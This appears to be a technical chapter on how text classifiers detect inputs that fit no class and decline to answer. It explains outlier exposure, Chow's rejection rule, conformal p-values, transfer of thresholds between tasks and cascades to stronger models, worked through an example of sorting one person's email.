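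### Training with known outliers

A detector can also learn from examples of what it should reject. In outlier exposure, a classifier trains on familiar inputs with their right classes and on foreign inputs for which it should give every class the same probability. The quantity it minimises is

average loss on familiar inputs + α × average loss on foreign inputs,

where α sets how much the foreign inputs count.

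Li and colleagues found that this improved detection on most sets of images from unknown classes. But it lowered accuracy by more than 10% on altered versions of familiar images, such as blurred ones, because the classifier had learned to assign low confidence to anything unusual. For Ines, this could mean less reliable answers about important emails in an unfamiliar style.

Adding an "other" class works best when its training examples resemble the foreign inputs that turn up later. Li and colleagues trained a classifier on keyboards and porcupines, with cups and skyscrapers as "other". It recognised bottles and cans as "other", but often failed on hamsters and mice, which are more like porcupines. Likewise, misdirected appointments that Ines labelled as "none" might not teach a trained classifier to recognise a debt notice to the previous tenant as "none".

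Hofmann and colleagues found that known outliers improved their detector for news articles, and that adding more improved it further. They used up to 10,000 outliers from a large and varied web collection. Ines could use such texts without labelling anything, but they would mostly train a detector to recognise texts very unlike her examples. Her own misdirected mail would be much more useful, but she may have only two or three such messages.

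### When can a detector be learned at all?

Part of the difficulty is mathematical and would remain even with millions of covered examples. Suppose Ines often gets appointment confirmations that don't name the patient. In one case, nobody else's confirmations ever reach her, so a detector should accept them all. In another, a clinic keeps sending her a neighbour's confirmations, and so many arrive that a detector should reject every confirmation without a name. Her covered emails look the same in both cases, so a detector built only from those emails must behave the same way in both, and it will be wrong in one.

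*Is Out-of-Distribution Detection Learnable?* (Fang, Li and colleagues, 2022) uses a standard definition of learning, under which a method's error must get close to the best achievable as the number of examples grows. The paper proves that this is impossible in several settings but possible under certain conditions, which limit what the familiar and foreign inputs can look like. For example, detection becomes much easier if the two never overlap.

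*Revisiting Out-of-Distribution Detection in Semantic Difference Space* (2024) cites a guarantee for the Mahalanobis distance that relies on the stronger assumption that the familiar data form a mixture of normal distributions. The paper also argues that the classes a classifier learns to separate limit which changes it can detect, even in principle. That argument fits the experiment with cats and dogs. Similarly, a classifier trained only to separate important from unimportant emails need not learn who an appointment is for.

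### In defence of the scores

A score that measures the wrong thing can still be useful if it usually detects foreign texts correctly. It often does when those texts are very unlike the examples, as the results for casual chats and film reviews show. Balachandran agrees with much of the objection but found that, for most foreign texts closer to the examples, the gap between detectors and a model with labelled foreign examples was modest, at 0.02 to 0.10 in AUROC. The largest gap was 0.29, for the Mac newsgroup.

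Some reported failures also come from flaws in the test. In one of Balachandran's tests on scanned documents, a detector had an AUROC of 0.33, far worse than chance. Memos were meant to be the unfamiliar class, but the documents used to build the detector included memos, so scoring them as familiar was correct. After Balachandran removed the memos and retrained the model, the AUROC for memos rose to 0.91.

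Ganguly and colleagues argue that modelling what is acceptable is better than listing everything that is not. Their detector learned only from harmless requests to chatbots. When set to catch 95% of the offensive posts in one collection, it wrongly flagged 2% of harmless requests, compared with 75% for the best competing method. However, the offensive posts came from Twitter, so the detector may have partly relied on differences between tweets and chatbot requests. The result doesn't show how well it would separate offensive tweets from harmless ones.

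Li and colleagues acknowledge that training on many kinds of data reduces the problem, because a model then learns features that its final classes don't require. Modern embeddings and language models have this advantage, so they can represent the difference between Ines's appointment and Mr Haugen's even though nobody trained them on her mail. But a distance score gives that difference no special weight among the hundreds of others between two emails, while a class description such as "appointments for me or my son" singles it out.

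### Rare features and familiar words

As the invitation and the hospital's message suggested at the outset, distance scores can confuse rare covered emails with emails that fit no class. A detector based on the nearest example would probably treat four of Ines's emails as follows:

| | Similar to one of her examples | Unlike all of them |
|---|---|---|
| Fits a class | The dentist's next reminder: accepted, correctly | Her sister's rhymed invitation: rejected, wrongly |
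| Fits no class | Mr Haugen's operation: accepted, wrongly | The page of garbled characters: rejected, correctly |

With few examples, the error in the top right corner can be very common. Suppose 20 of 1,000 emails fit no class, and the detector rejects half of those 20 because they look unfamiliar. If half of her 980 covered emails resemble none of her ten examples, as in the earlier estimate, the detector would also reject 490 covered emails. Only 2% of the 500 rejected emails would fit no class, the same share as in all her mail, so checking the rejected emails would be no better than checking emails at random.

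Distance scores also miss many of the rare features that lead to wrong classifications. The detector would accept the contact lens coupon because it is close to the shoe sale, and the classifier would archive it. A rare feature raises the distance only if it changes the email as a whole, so a single decisive word may barely affect the distance.

She could reduce false rejections by measuring the distance to her 1,000 stored emails instead of her ten examples. Her sister's invitation might still stand out, but parcel notices and bank statements would not. The detector would then mainly flag emails unlike those already in her mailbox, such as the garbled page. It would accept a debt notice to the previous tenant if she had received others like it.

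## Setting and testing the point at which the classifier declines

Ines has to choose the score beyond which the classifier declines, whether that score is the probability of "none" or a distance from her examples. She can calculate this threshold if she knows how bad each kind of mistake would be for her.

Suppose for now that every email fits one of her classes, so the only reason to decline is doubt about which one. Let a wrong class cost 1 and a declined email cost c, since she then has to sort it herself. If the most likely class has probability p, accepting it costs 1 − p on average, and declining costs c. Declining is cheaper when 1 − p is greater than c, which means that the classifier should decline whenever

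p < 1 − c.

This is Chow's rule, published in 1970. If Ines loses ten minutes on average to a wrongly sorted email and spends two sorting a declined one, c is 0.2 and the classifier should decline when its top probability is below 80%. At 70%, accepting would lose her three minutes on average, one more than declining. With two classes, the top probability is never below 50%, so the classifier should never decline if declining is more than half as bad as an error.

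When some mistakes are worse than others, the same comparison gives each class its own threshold. If archiving an important email wastes ten minutes, leaving a promotion in the inbox wastes one minute and checking an email takes half a minute, the classifier should archive emails with less than a 5% probability of being important, keep those above 50% and decline the rest. The trained model that gave the contact lens coupon a 23% probability of being important would then have set it aside instead of archiving it. Lucca's cost-based threshold used the same idea, without the option of declining.

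The rule needs good probability estimates, though not exact ones. *Classification with Rejection Based on Cost-sensitive Classification* (Charoenphakdee, Cui and colleagues, 2020) points out that with c at 0.2, it makes no difference whether the true probability is 88% or 96%, because both are above the 80% threshold. The paper therefore trains classifiers only to determine whether the probability exceeds the threshold. According to *Multiple Reject Thresholds for Improving Classification Reliability* (2000), Chow's rule no longer gives the best trade-off if the estimates contain errors. That paper proposes a separate threshold for each class. A classifier built from ten examples probably has large errors, so Ines should treat the 80% as a starting point.

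### When no class may fit

*Classification with Reject Option* (2025) distinguishes between ambiguity rejection, where the right class is in doubt, and novelty rejection, where the classifier had little or no similar training data. The basic form of Chow's rule handles only ambiguity. If the classifier gives the hospital's message to Mr Haugen a 95% probability of being important, the rule accepts it, even if the training data contained nothing similar.

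Franc, Prusa and Paplham (2023), in *Reject option models comprising out-of-distribution detection*, extend the rule to inputs that fit no class. The classifier should decline when

r + (e₂ − e₃) × π/(1 − π) × g > e₁.

Here r is the expected cost of a wrong class if the email is covered, and π is the share of emails that fit no class. The ratio g is how many times as common such an email is among no-class emails as among covered ones. Declining a covered email costs e₁, classifying a no-class email costs e₂, and declining a no-class email costs e₃. If π is zero, the rule reduces to Chow's rule.

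For the hospital's message, r is 0.05. Suppose that classifying a no-class email is as bad as choosing a wrong class, and declining any email is 0.2 times as bad. If 2% of Ines's mail fits no class, the classifier should decline only if g is above 9. If 20% fits no class, g only has to exceed 0.75, because weaker evidence is enough when no-class emails are more common.

*Plugin estimators for selective classification with out-of-distribution detection* (2023) arrives at a similar combination of class probability and g. Franc and colleagues also compared a combined score with single scores on synthetic data, requiring each to accept at least 70% of covered inputs and at most 20% of the others. The combined score had an error rate of 13.3% on the covered inputs it accepted, while a single score with the same AUROC (0.88) had an error rate of 15.7%.

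Ines can't calculate g because she doesn't know what her future no-class emails will look like. But if the classifier offers a "none" option with reasonably accurate probabilities, she can treat "none" as one more way for a class to be wrong and apply Chow's rule as before. In the earlier example, the menu picked "important" for the hospital's message with a probability of only 45%, well below 80%, so the classifier declines under Chow's rule. A threshold can also partly correct for poor probabilities. Zhong and colleagues used one to raise Jev's correct rejections from 7% to 79%.

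### Most flags are wrong when no-class texts are rare

Suppose a detector has a detection rate of 85% and a false-rejection rate of 5%, and 2% of emails fit no class. Among 1,000 emails, 20 fit no class, and the detector flags 17 of them. It also flags 49 of the other 980, so only 17 of its 66 flags are correct.

| Share of emails that fit no class | Correct flags per 1,000 emails | False flags per 1,000 emails | Share of flags that are correct |
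|---|---|---|---|
| 0.5% | 4 | 50 | 8% |
| 2% | 17 | 49 | 26% |
| 10% | 85 | 45 | 65% |
| 18% | 153 | 41 | 79% |

The share of texts that fit no class in the last row matches that of the CLINC150 test requests, so a detector that does well on CLINC150 may produce mostly false flags in an ordinary inbox. The 10% row is closer to the share expected when sorting emails by project, since about 11% of the emails in Lucca's first round fit no project.

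Better detection would hardly help Ines when only 2% of her emails fit no class. Even if the detector caught all 20 no-class emails, only 29% of its flags would be correct. To make half of them correct at the original detection rate, she would have to lower the false-rejection rate to about 1.7%.

The detector reduces the share of sorted emails that fit no class from 2% to 0.3%, or three of the 934 it accepts. Whether this is worth 49 false flags depends on how serious a missed no-class email would be for her.

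### Conformal p-values

Ines may prefer to limit the false-rejection rate directly. Conformal p-values let her do this with any rejection score, even one whose numbers have no clear meaning. Bates, Candès and colleagues (2021), in *Testing for Outliers with Conformal p-values*, describe the method, which works as follows:

1. Ines fixes the classifier and its rejection score.
2. She takes n covered emails that played no part in building either, and a program scores them.
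3. When a new email arrives, the program counts how many of the n emails have a score at least as high. If there are k, the p-value is (k + 1)/(n + 1).
4. The classifier declines if the p-value is at or below her limit, such as 5%.

If 19 held-out emails and one new covered email come from the same mail, each of the 20 is equally likely to have the highest score, so the new one scores highest one time in 20. Its p-value is as low as 1/20 only in that case, so the false-rejection rate is 5%.

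With n held-out emails, the smallest possible p-value is 1/(n + 1). For 18 emails that is 5.3%, so a classifier with a 5% limit would never decline anything. Ines needs at least 19 held-out emails for a 5% limit and 99 for a 1% limit. She only has to know that each email fits one of her classes, which is usually quicker than deciding which class it fits.

Suppose the two highest scores among her 19 emails are 0.80, for her sister's rhymed invitation, and 0.40, for the recall notice. The garbled page, with a score of 0.90, gets a p-value of 1/20, and the classifier declines it. The minutes meant for another Ines (0.70) and the debt notice to the previous tenant (0.55) both get 2/20, so the classifier accepts them. It also accepts the message about Mr Haugen's operation, which scored only 0.20. The method limits false rejections but doesn't guarantee that the classifier will detect texts that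 fit no class. Here it accepted the minutes and the debt notice because one unusual covered email, the invitation, scored higher than both.

### What the 5% means for one person

The 5% is an average over many possible sets of held-out emails, and Ines has only one. Bates and colleagues give the distribution of the actual false-rejection rate, which for 19 emails and a 5% limit is a beta distribution with parameters 1 and 19. About one user in seven would have a rate above 10%, and one in 20 above 14.6%. With 99 held-out emails, one user in 20 would still have a rate above 9%.

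*Reliable Statistical Guarantees for Conformal Predictors with Small Datasets* (2025) shows the same problem by reducing a held-out set from 1,000 cases to 100. The results then varied so much that the average guarantee was a poor guide to what one user would get.

Ines can ask for a stronger guarantee. If the classifier declines only emails that score higher than every held-out email, she needs 45 held-out emails to be 90% sure that its false-rejection rate is at most 5%. The formula for the chance of missing a rare feature gives this number, since 0.95^45 is just under 10%.

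A low false-rejection rate doesn't ensure that most flags are correct. Bates and colleagues prove that applying the Benjamini–Hochberg procedure to conformal p-values can control the false discovery rate, the expected share of flags that are wrong. For a batch of m emails and a tolerated share q of wrong flags, the program finds the largest k for which the kth smallest p-value is at most kq/m, then flags the k emails with the smallest p-values.

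This takes more held-out emails. Suppose two emails in a batch of 100 fit no class and Ines accepts that half of the flags may be wrong. For the program to flag just those two, both need p-values of at most 1%, so she needs 99 held-out emails. If she wants at most 10% of the flags to be wrong, she needs 499.

### Exchangeability

The guarantees above assume that the held-out emails and new covered emails are exchangeable, meaning that every order in which they could have arrived is equally probable. Independent random draws from the same mail are exchangeable. If new covered emails tend to score higher than the held-out ones did, the argument fails, because a new email is no longer equally likely to take each place in the ranking.

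Distribution shift has this effect. Suppose Ines joins the choir after setting her threshold, rehearsal plans become 10% of her covered mail, and all of them score higher than the held-out emails. The classifier declines all the rehearsal plans and 5% of the rest, so its false-rejection rate rises to 14.5%. According to *Conformal Prediction via Transported Beta Laws* (2026), the actual rates may not follow the usual beta distribution when there is shift or when the texts depend on one another, as emails from the same thread do.

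Ines can also break exchangeability herself. If she revises her descriptions after reading the held-out emails, those emails will fit the descriptions better than new ones do, and the threshold will be too strict. If she adds unusual emails that she found by searching to the held-out set, the threshold will probably be too lenient. She needs a new random sample because only eight of the 20 emails in her labelling plan were chosen at random, which is too few for even a 10% limit, and she has already used those eight to build the classifier.

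### Allowing for labels that have not appeared yet

Conformal methods can also return a prediction set, a list of plausible classes that includes the right one with a chosen probability, such as 90%. Standard conformal methods only list classes that have already appeared, so if half of all new texts belong to new classes, the sets can include the right class at most half the time, whatever probability was chosen.

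Xie and colleagues solve this in conformal Good–Turing classification with a symbol, the joker, that stands for every label not yet seen. The method leaves the joker out of the prediction set only if a test gives enough evidence that the next label is not new.

Suppose Ines has filed 30 emails under eight labels, three of which she has used only once. The p-value for a new label is (3 + 1)/(30 + 1) = 4/31, or about 13%. This is the Good–Turing estimate, 3/30, with one added to the numerator and denominator. If the 31st email has a new label, then four of the 31 emails, including the 31st, have a label that no other email has. Under exchangeability, each of the 31 is equally likely to have arrived last, so the chance that one of those four did is 4/31.

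If she allows a 5% error rate for this test, 13% is too high to rule out a new label, and every prediction set will include the joker. This version of the test is called feature-blind because it ignores the content of the new email. With three labels used once, she would need at least 79 filed emails before the test could leave out the joker.

A second version uses the emails' content. It scores how closely an email resembles those filed under labels she has used at least twice, then compares the new email's score with those of the three one-off emails. If the new email scores higher than all three, the p-value falls to 1/31, or 3.2%, and the method leaves out the joker. Each one-off email that scores at least as high as the new one adds 1/31 to the p-value.

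Xie and colleagues tested the method on photos of 2,000 celebrities, using prediction sets that were meant to include the right person 80% of the time:

| | 2,000 reference photos | 6,000 reference photos |
|---|---|---|
| Test photos of people not in the reference photos | 33% | 5% |
| Sets that included the right person or, for new people, the joker | 80% | 80% |
| Average number of names per set | 1.8 | 1.7 |
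| Sets with the joker | 77% | 18% |
| New people covered by the joker | 92% | 55% |

The two strongest alternatives combined existing novelty scores with conformal prediction. They needed about 30 names per set with 2,000 photos and just under seven with 6,000, but one of them covered 83% of new people with 6,000 photos.

The joker appeared far more often than new people did. As a result, many sets only narrowed the answer to one or two known people or somebody new. The 55% is possible because the guarantee limits how often a label is new and the joker is missing. When new labels are rare, the method can meet that limit without using the joker, and it did so in tests with larger photo collections. The guarantee for small samples covers only versions with fixed error limits, so it doesn't cover the version in the table, which adjusts its limits to the data. Xie and colleagues leave distribution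 shift to future work.

For Ines, the method suits a growing set of project folders better than a two-class filter. If she had labelled all 30 emails as either important or unimportant, using each label several times, the p-value would be 1/31 for every new email. With a 5% limit, the method would never use the joker, and the email about Mr Haugen's operation would go into one of the two classes.

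### A threshold moved from one task to another

Ines could avoid this work if she could copy a threshold that works elsewhere. *Benchmarking candidate coverage and rejection policy transfer in typed decision models* tested such copying in October 2026 with Jev and Laya, the two models in the benchmark that return probabilities. It used the news, encyclopaedia and emotion texts described earlier, plus questions from the TREC collection, which the models sorted by the type of answer needed, such as a person or a number.

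For each task, the researchers paired each of 80 calibration texts with two menus, one with the right class and one without it. Each menu listed two classes and "none". Using these 80 pairs of menus, they chose the threshold for the probability of "none" that detected the most cases where the right class was missing while wrongly rejecting at most 5% of cases where it was present. They then applied this threshold unchanged to new texts from all four tasks.

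The results for Jev were as follows. Each cell gives the detection rate followed by the false-rejection rate.

| Threshold set on | News | Encyclopaedia | Emotion | Questions |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| News | 83% / 3% | 98% / 3% | 78% / 40% | 76% / 4% |
| Encyclopaedia (DBpedia) | 92% / 10% | 100% / 7% | 92% / 69% | 88% / 9% |
| Emotion | 0% / 0% | 0% / 0% | 0% / 0% | 0% / 0% |
| Questions | 84% / 6% | 100% / 3% | 86% / 50% | 83% / 7% |

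The DBpedia threshold of 6% rejected 69.3% of the covered emotion texts (95% interval 62.0% to 76.5%). It worked well on encyclopaedia entries because Jev rarely gives "none" much probability when the right class is among the options. On emotion texts, Jev often gives "none" more than 6% even when the right emotion is available.

The emotion threshold failed in the opposite way. Only a threshold of 100% met the 5% limit, and since a probability can't exceed 100%, the classifier never declined. Its false-rejection rate of zero is misleading unless reported with its detection rate, which was also zero.

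Laya had similar problems, in part on the same pairs of tasks:

| Threshold set on | News | Encyclopaedia | Emotion | Questions |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| News | 86% / 3% | 89% / 5% | 69% / 34% | 99% / 67% |
| Encyclopaedia (DBpedia) | 86% / 4% | 90% / 6% | 71% / 35% | 99% / 70% |
| Emotion | 53% / 0% | 47% / 2% | 21% / 8% | 87% / 22% |
| Questions | 14% / 0% | 9% / 0% | 1% / 0% | 27% / 4% |

For each model, six of the 12 transfers to another task had a false-rejection rate above 5%. Three of those six remain without the TREC questions, which are supplementary in the benchmark because one of their six classes is missing from the test data.

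Setting the threshold on the task itself usually worked better, but some of those thresholds still wrongly rejected more new texts than the limit allowed, partly because of how the researchers chose them. A limit of 5% of 80 covered texts allows four wrong rejections, so the threshold can be as low as the fifth-highest score. On average, 5/81 of new covered texts, or 6.2%, score above the fifth-highest of 80. A conformal threshold would have used the fourth-highest score, which an average of 4.9% of new covered texts exceed.

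A new threshold can't fix a score that ranks texts badly. With 13 encyclopaedia classes and a larger calibration set, Jev's probability of "none" had an AUROC of 0.99, and a new threshold raised its detection rate from 82% to 99% with 4% false rejections. With five emotions, the AUROC was 0.70. A new threshold lowered false rejections from 25% to 8%, but also lowered detection from 53% to 25%.

The tests used balanced data and one version of each model, so the exact rates won't apply to Ines's inbox. But she would be unwise to reuse her email filter's threshold in a classifier that sorts the same mail by project.

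### Three reasons for a missing answer

The benchmark also used CLINC150 requests to compare three ways in which the right answer can be missing from a menu. The researchers could remove it on purpose and put a wrong one in its place. The search program that filled the menu could fail to find it. Or the request could be truly out of scope, with no right answer among the 150 types. The detection rates for menus with five ordinary options were:

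| Why the right answer was missing | Requests | Laya | Jev | Qwen2.5-7B |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| The researchers removed it | 300 | 86% | 64% | 45% |
| The search program missed it | 11 | 91% | 73% | 55% |
| The request was out of scope | 100 | 92% | 77% | 67% |

All three models did worst when the researchers had removed the right type from the menu. Those menus contained the five wrong types most similar to the request, which were probably closer matches than an out-of-scope request usually has. Laya had high detection rates, but its false rejection rate was about 30%, compared with 3% to 4% for the other two models.

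The middle row covers too few requests to tell the models apart with much confidence. Jev detected 8 of the 11 misses, so its true detection rate could plausibly be anywhere from 43% to 90%.

The longer menus made Laya reject many covered requests, but they also reduced the search program's misses, from 31 of 300 with two types on the menu to 5 of 300 with ten. Measuring only the search program would have shown this improvement but not the rejections.

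A simple keyword program shows how misleading the artificial test can be. It searched all 150 types and rejected a menu if its top result wasn't there. It detected 82% of the cases where the researchers had removed the answer, but none of the search misses or out-of-scope requests, because the same search had filled those menus and its top result was always on them.

### Which no-class texts to collect

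Leaving out one class is the easiest way to get test material, because Ines already has emails for it. With several project folders, she can delete one folder's description and see whether the classifier declines its emails. But this only tests kinds of email that she has already thought of, and the CLINC150 results show that the rate can differ from the rate on true no-class texts. The result also depends on which class she leaves out, because another description may fairly cover some of its emails. With only two classes, removing one leaves a different task. She should therefore collect several kinds of text:

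| Kind of text | Example | How to get it |
|---|---|---|
| Real no-class emails | The debt notice to the previous tenant | Search the archive for other people's names |
| Near cases | The dentist's reminder, addressed to a stranger | Copy covered emails and change the names and details |
| Far cases | A page of garbled characters, a recipe | Take them from any text collection |
| A left-out class | Emails from one project folder | Remove its description, if there are several classes |

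Each pair of near cases has an original that the classifier should accept and a copy that it should decline. If it declines both, it may be reacting to something they share, such as an unusual layout.

She should keep her no-class texts out of the prompt and choose the threshold without them. This is easy with a conformal threshold, because she can set it using only emails that fit one of her classes. If she instead uses her no-class texts to pick the best of several thresholds, she needs other no-class texts for the final test.

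### Which rates to report

To measure the false-rejection rate, Ines can run the classifier on 300 random stored emails that she hasn't used yet. She only has to read the ones it declines. Suppose it declines 18 and she finds that 15 of those fit a class. Nearly all of the 282 accepted emails fit a class too, so the rate is about 15 out of 295. A few no-class emails among the accepted ones would barely change it.

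She should also label perhaps 50 random accepted emails, before seeing the predictions, and check whether the classifier put the covered ones in the right class. Otherwise she could overlook that a detector with a good AUROC leaves many ordinary errors among the accepted emails. Her results might look like this, with Wilson intervals:

| Rate | Result | 95% interval |
|---|---|---|
| Detection of real no-class emails | 3 of 3 | 44% to 100% |
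| Detection of near cases | 15 of 20 | 53% to 89% |
| Detection of far cases | 20 of 20 | 84% to 100% |
| False rejection | 15 of 295 | 3% to 8% |
| Accuracy on accepted covered emails | 45 of 50 | 79% to 96% |

She should not combine the first three rows. Together they give 38 out of 43, or 88%, but she could raise that figure just by adding more far cases. The near cases are probably the best guide to messages like Mr Haugen's, although she made them herself.

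Even a perfect result needs an interval. In an earlier stage of the benchmark, Jev wrongly rejected none of 109 covered questions, but the true rate could still be as high as 3.4%. If Ines tests the same email with several menus or wordings, she should average its results and count it as one email, as the benchmark did. *Benchmarking non-conformity score functions in conformal prediction* (2026) adds that the results depend on chance both in which emails set the threshold and in which emails test it. The intervals in her table cover only the chance in the test emails, so they apply to her current threshold and don't show how the results might differ if she had set it with another 45 held-out emails.

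Finally, she should convert the rates into flags per 1,000 emails. If 2% of her mail fits no class and most of it resembles the near cases, the detector would correctly flag about 15 emails (range 11 to 18) and wrongly flag about 50 (range 30 to 80). The 2% is uncertain because she has seen only three no-class emails among the 300.

She should save the test texts and run them again whenever she changes a description, adds a class or gets a new version of the model. If the scores of the held-out emails have changed, she also has to recalculate the threshold. She can reuse the same held-out emails for this as long as they still represent her mail and she hasn't used them to revise the descriptions.

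## Handling flagged texts and checking the rest while the classifier is in use

Once Ines has set her threshold, she needs a way to handle the emails beyond it. The email agent in Lucca's study could draft a reply, create a task, ignore an email or leave it alone. An agent that can also flag emails has four more options: ask the owner, pass the email to a stronger model, take the action that would do the least harm if wrong, or hold the email until more information arrives.

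Asking the owner is best when only they know the answer, as with a new sender or the contact lens coupon. Lucca tested a rule that flagged an email to the owner, instead of ignoring it, when the classifier predicted both that it was noise and that it needed a reply or a task. With the logistic regression, the rule flagged five of 231 emails, three of which the program would otherwise have wrongly ignored. The program still ignored nine others that needed action, because their predictions didn't contradict each other. With Nimble v4-max, the rule flagged four emails, none of which the program would have wrongly ignored.

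A stronger model is the better choice when the answer is in the email but takes some working out, such as whether a long thread ends with a question for Ines. It can't supply a preference she hasn't stated.

The least harmful default makes sense when a mistake would do less harm than interrupting the user with a question. For Ines, this usually means leaving the email in the inbox without a draft or a task. *An evaluation of Naive Bayesian anti-spam filtering* (2000) shows how much the default matters. When the filter deleted blocked emails, the study treated losing a legitimate email as 999 times as bad as letting a spam email through, and the filter wasn't worth using. When senders could resend blocked emails to a private address, the study used weights of 9 and 1 instead, and the same filter was useful. A filter should block an email only if its probability of being spam is above 99.9%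 for a weight of 999, 90% for a weight of 9, and 50% for a weight of 1.

Holding an email works if a delay would do little harm and new information is likely to arrive. An email about a project Ines doesn't recognise can wait a day for the next message in the thread, but the hospital's message about Thursday's operation can't. Every held email needs a date on which it returns to the inbox.

### Questions about 50 emails a day

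If Ines gets 50 emails a day and spends half a minute on each question, the burden depends on the flag rate as follows:

| Share of emails flagged | Questions a day | Questions a week | Minutes a week |
|---|---|---|---|
| 2% | 1 | 7 | 4 |
| 6.6% | 3.3 | 23 | 12 |
| 20% | 10 | 70 | 35 |

The middle row shows the detector from the previous section that flagged 66 of 1,000 emails. With this detector, only about six of the 23 weekly questions would be about emails that fit no class.

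Three interruptions a day may not be tolerable, even though twelve minutes a week is. The program could collect the questions in one daily list and group similar emails so that Ines can sort several with one answer. If she doesn't answer, the emails can stay in her inbox marked "unsure".

### Passing doubtful texts to a stronger model

A cascade accepts a small model's confident predictions and escalates the other cases to a larger model. According to *Do Small Language Models Know When They're Wrong?* (2026), this improves results only if the low-confidence cases are harder and the larger model does better on them. Both conditions held when small and large models from three families graded students' answers. The small models' agreement with human graders (kappa, where 0 is chance and 1 is perfect) was 0.37 to 0.62 lower on the escalated answers than on the others. The large models' agreement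 on the escalated answers was 0.17 to 0.26 higher than the small models'.

Escalating uncertain texts to a larger model helps much more than asking the same model again. In *JevCascade*, Li and Chen (2026) sorted 250 requests from CLINC150 with a small decision model and escalated the least confident cases to a larger version. This reached 76.0% accuracy at 2.4 times the cost of using the small model once. Averaging the small model's answers over different orders of the options reached only 65.2% at 2.0 times the cost. The cascade depends on a useful confidence score. Escalating by confidence beat escalating at random on all five additional datasets for one family of models, but not always for another.

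Li, Miao and colleagues (2026) ran the most thorough test, in *JEV-as-a-Judge*. Jev chose the better of two chatbot answers, and GPT-6 Astra took over when Jev's confidence was too low. For the first two rows of the table, the researchers set a threshold of 90% before looking at the test results. The last row comes from a live test on two new sets of questions, with thresholds of 95% and 99%.

| Test pairs | Jev alone | GPT-6 Astra alone | Cascade | Escalated | Cost relative to GPT-6 Astra |
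|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Mostly ordinary preferences (1,340) | 92.8% | 92.4% | 93.7% | 25% | 27% |
| Difficult questions of correctness (270) | 81.3% | 93.0% | 92.2% | 65% | 67% |
| New questions, live test (570) | 76.1% | 90.2% | 90.2% | 74% | 76% |

The cascade stayed close to GPT-6 Astra's accuracy or exceeded it in all three tests, but it saved little money where Jev was weak.

Li and colleagues recommend setting the threshold with about 100 labelled examples. For each possible threshold, they estimate how much accuracy the cascade would lose compared with the stronger model alone. They then choose the loosest threshold that keeps even a pessimistic estimate of the loss to two points or less. In simulations, this cut the risk of losing more than two points from about 45% to about 5%. Ines's 20 labels are too few for this method. If both systems happened to get all 20 emails right,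 the formula's margin of error would be zero, and the threshold would pass whatever the true loss was.

### When the first model is confidently wrong

A cascade never escalates a confident error. On the ordinary preferences, Jev was wrong 1.8% of the time when its confidence was at least 90%. That figure was 7.9% on another benchmark, where the worse answer was written more elaborately than the better one, and a cascade with a 90% threshold would have scored one point below GPT-6 Astra there. Jev did worst at detecting made-up claims in 200 chatbot replies without a reference text. It was right 53.5% of the time with an average confidence of 91%, and its confidence was no better than chance at separating right answers from wrong ones.

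Escalating the confident errors to a language model might not have corrected them anyway. Rao and Callison-Burch (2026), in *Decision Models vs. LLMs as Rubric Judges*, had Jev and three language models rate texts such as essays and dialogues against written criteria. On Jev's 84 most confident errors across seven datasets, 96% of the language models' 252 ratings repeated Jev's wrong answer, compared with 50% expected if the errors had been independent. Some of the 84 errors were debatable, since human raters had disagreed on most of the cases that several people had rated. Cascades that started with Jev and escalated to these models beat the best single model by at most 2.7 points, even with thresholds chosen in hindsight, but on most datasets they matched the best language model for less than half its cost.

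By contrast, GPT-6 Astra corrected 60 of Jev's 75 errors on the difficult questions about correctness. The results probably differ because a stronger model can work out whether a proof or a program is correct, but not whether Ines wants a coupon. Asking Ines is therefore a better safeguard for her exceptions than using a stronger model.

### What her answer changes

Each answer or correction can improve the classifier in one of four ways:

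| What Ines realises | Change to the classifier | Example |
|---|---|---|
| It has never seen this kind of email | A new example | The recall of the child seat |
| A description is too broad or leaves something out | An added clause | "Except coupons for contact lenses" |
| Several flagged emails belong together | A new class | Messages from her tenants |
| She now wants something different | A changed criterion | The school bulletin is important |

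After changing a criterion, she also has to correct her saved labels. Otherwise, later tests will count the classifier's new, correct answers as errors.

An added clause can do the most damage, because the model applies it to every email. After the hospital's message to Mr Haugen, Ines might extend the description of "none" to cover "emails that address somebody other than me". This would catch the hospital's message, but also a dentist's letter to her son and every email in which a colleague greets somebody else and copies her in. If she gets one misdirected email a month and ten such emails from colleagues a week, the clause would fix one error a month and cause more than 40.

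To check for this, she can run the old and new descriptions on labelled emails that she didn't use to write either version. Suppose the old description gets 91 of 100 right, and the new one fixes one error but introduces four. She then narrows the clause to "emails that reached me by mistake and are meant for somebody outside my family and work". The narrowed version introduces no new errors on the 100 emails.

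The result is reassuring, but by the rule of three, the clause could still misfile up to 3% of her mail, or 1.5 emails a day. She can check further without labelling more emails by running both versions on her 1,000 stored emails and reading only those whose class changed. Running the old version twice shows how many changes to expect from the model's inconsistency alone.

### Letting people steer the revision

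Promptimizer, the comment filter by Wang and colleagues, includes a similar check. After the filter makes some mistakes, a language model suggests a reason for each, and the program groups mistakes with similar reasons. The model then proposes revisions, which can only add or edit a criterion for what to catch or not to catch. The program tests each revision on the comments the user has already labelled. Puffin, the version for YouTube creators, shows an estimate of how many mistakes each revision would fix and how many it would introduce, and the user picks one revision.

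Users can also start from a single mistake. A revision based on one comment may fit that comment too closely, so the program first prompts them to choose or correct an explanation of what went wrong. They can also edit the description directly.

In the experiment with 16 people, an automatic method called ProTeGi revised the same starting filters for three rounds, using only the participants' labels. Its average F1 was 0.75, compared with 0.76 for the steered filters, so steering made no measurable difference to performance. Yet all the participants preferred steering. On average, they found the steered revisions easier to understand and thought they improved the filter more. Wang and colleagues suggest that a few memorable corrections, or the effort people had put in, may have influenced this impression.

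The participants were only imagining managing a channel, and several fixed the first mistake they saw. Steering may help more when people know which errors matter to them. Steering also let one participant correct labels that no longer seemed right, while the automatic method kept using the original ones.

The creators who used Puffin built 41 filters, but the study recorded their impressions and didn't measure accuracy. Filters that needed information from outside the comment, such as what happened in the video, worked poorly. The creators were told to review the caught comments every other day, which reveals comments caught by mistake but not those the filter missed.

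### Errors that nobody sees

Flags have the same gap, because the classifier raises none when it confidently archives a recall notice, so Ines doesn't see the email. *Practical learning from one-sided feedback* (2007) warns that some learning methods can fail badly when people give feedback only on the items a classifier has accepted, as when they never open their spam folder. Ines's corrections would have this bias. She sees the promotions left in her inbox but not the emails archived by mistake, so every correction trains the classifier to archive more.

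Direct measurements of how often people notice wrongly archived emails are hard to find, but many people seldom or never report mistakes to their mail program. Some spend a lot of time looking for them. Heckerman (2023) writes in *Heckerthoughts* that he started the work on Microsoft's machine-learning spam filter and still spends at least an hour a month checking his junk mail for wrongly blocked messages. *"In vivo" spam filtering* cites an executive's argument that blocking even a little legitimate email defeats a filter's purpose, because users then have to review the spam folder.

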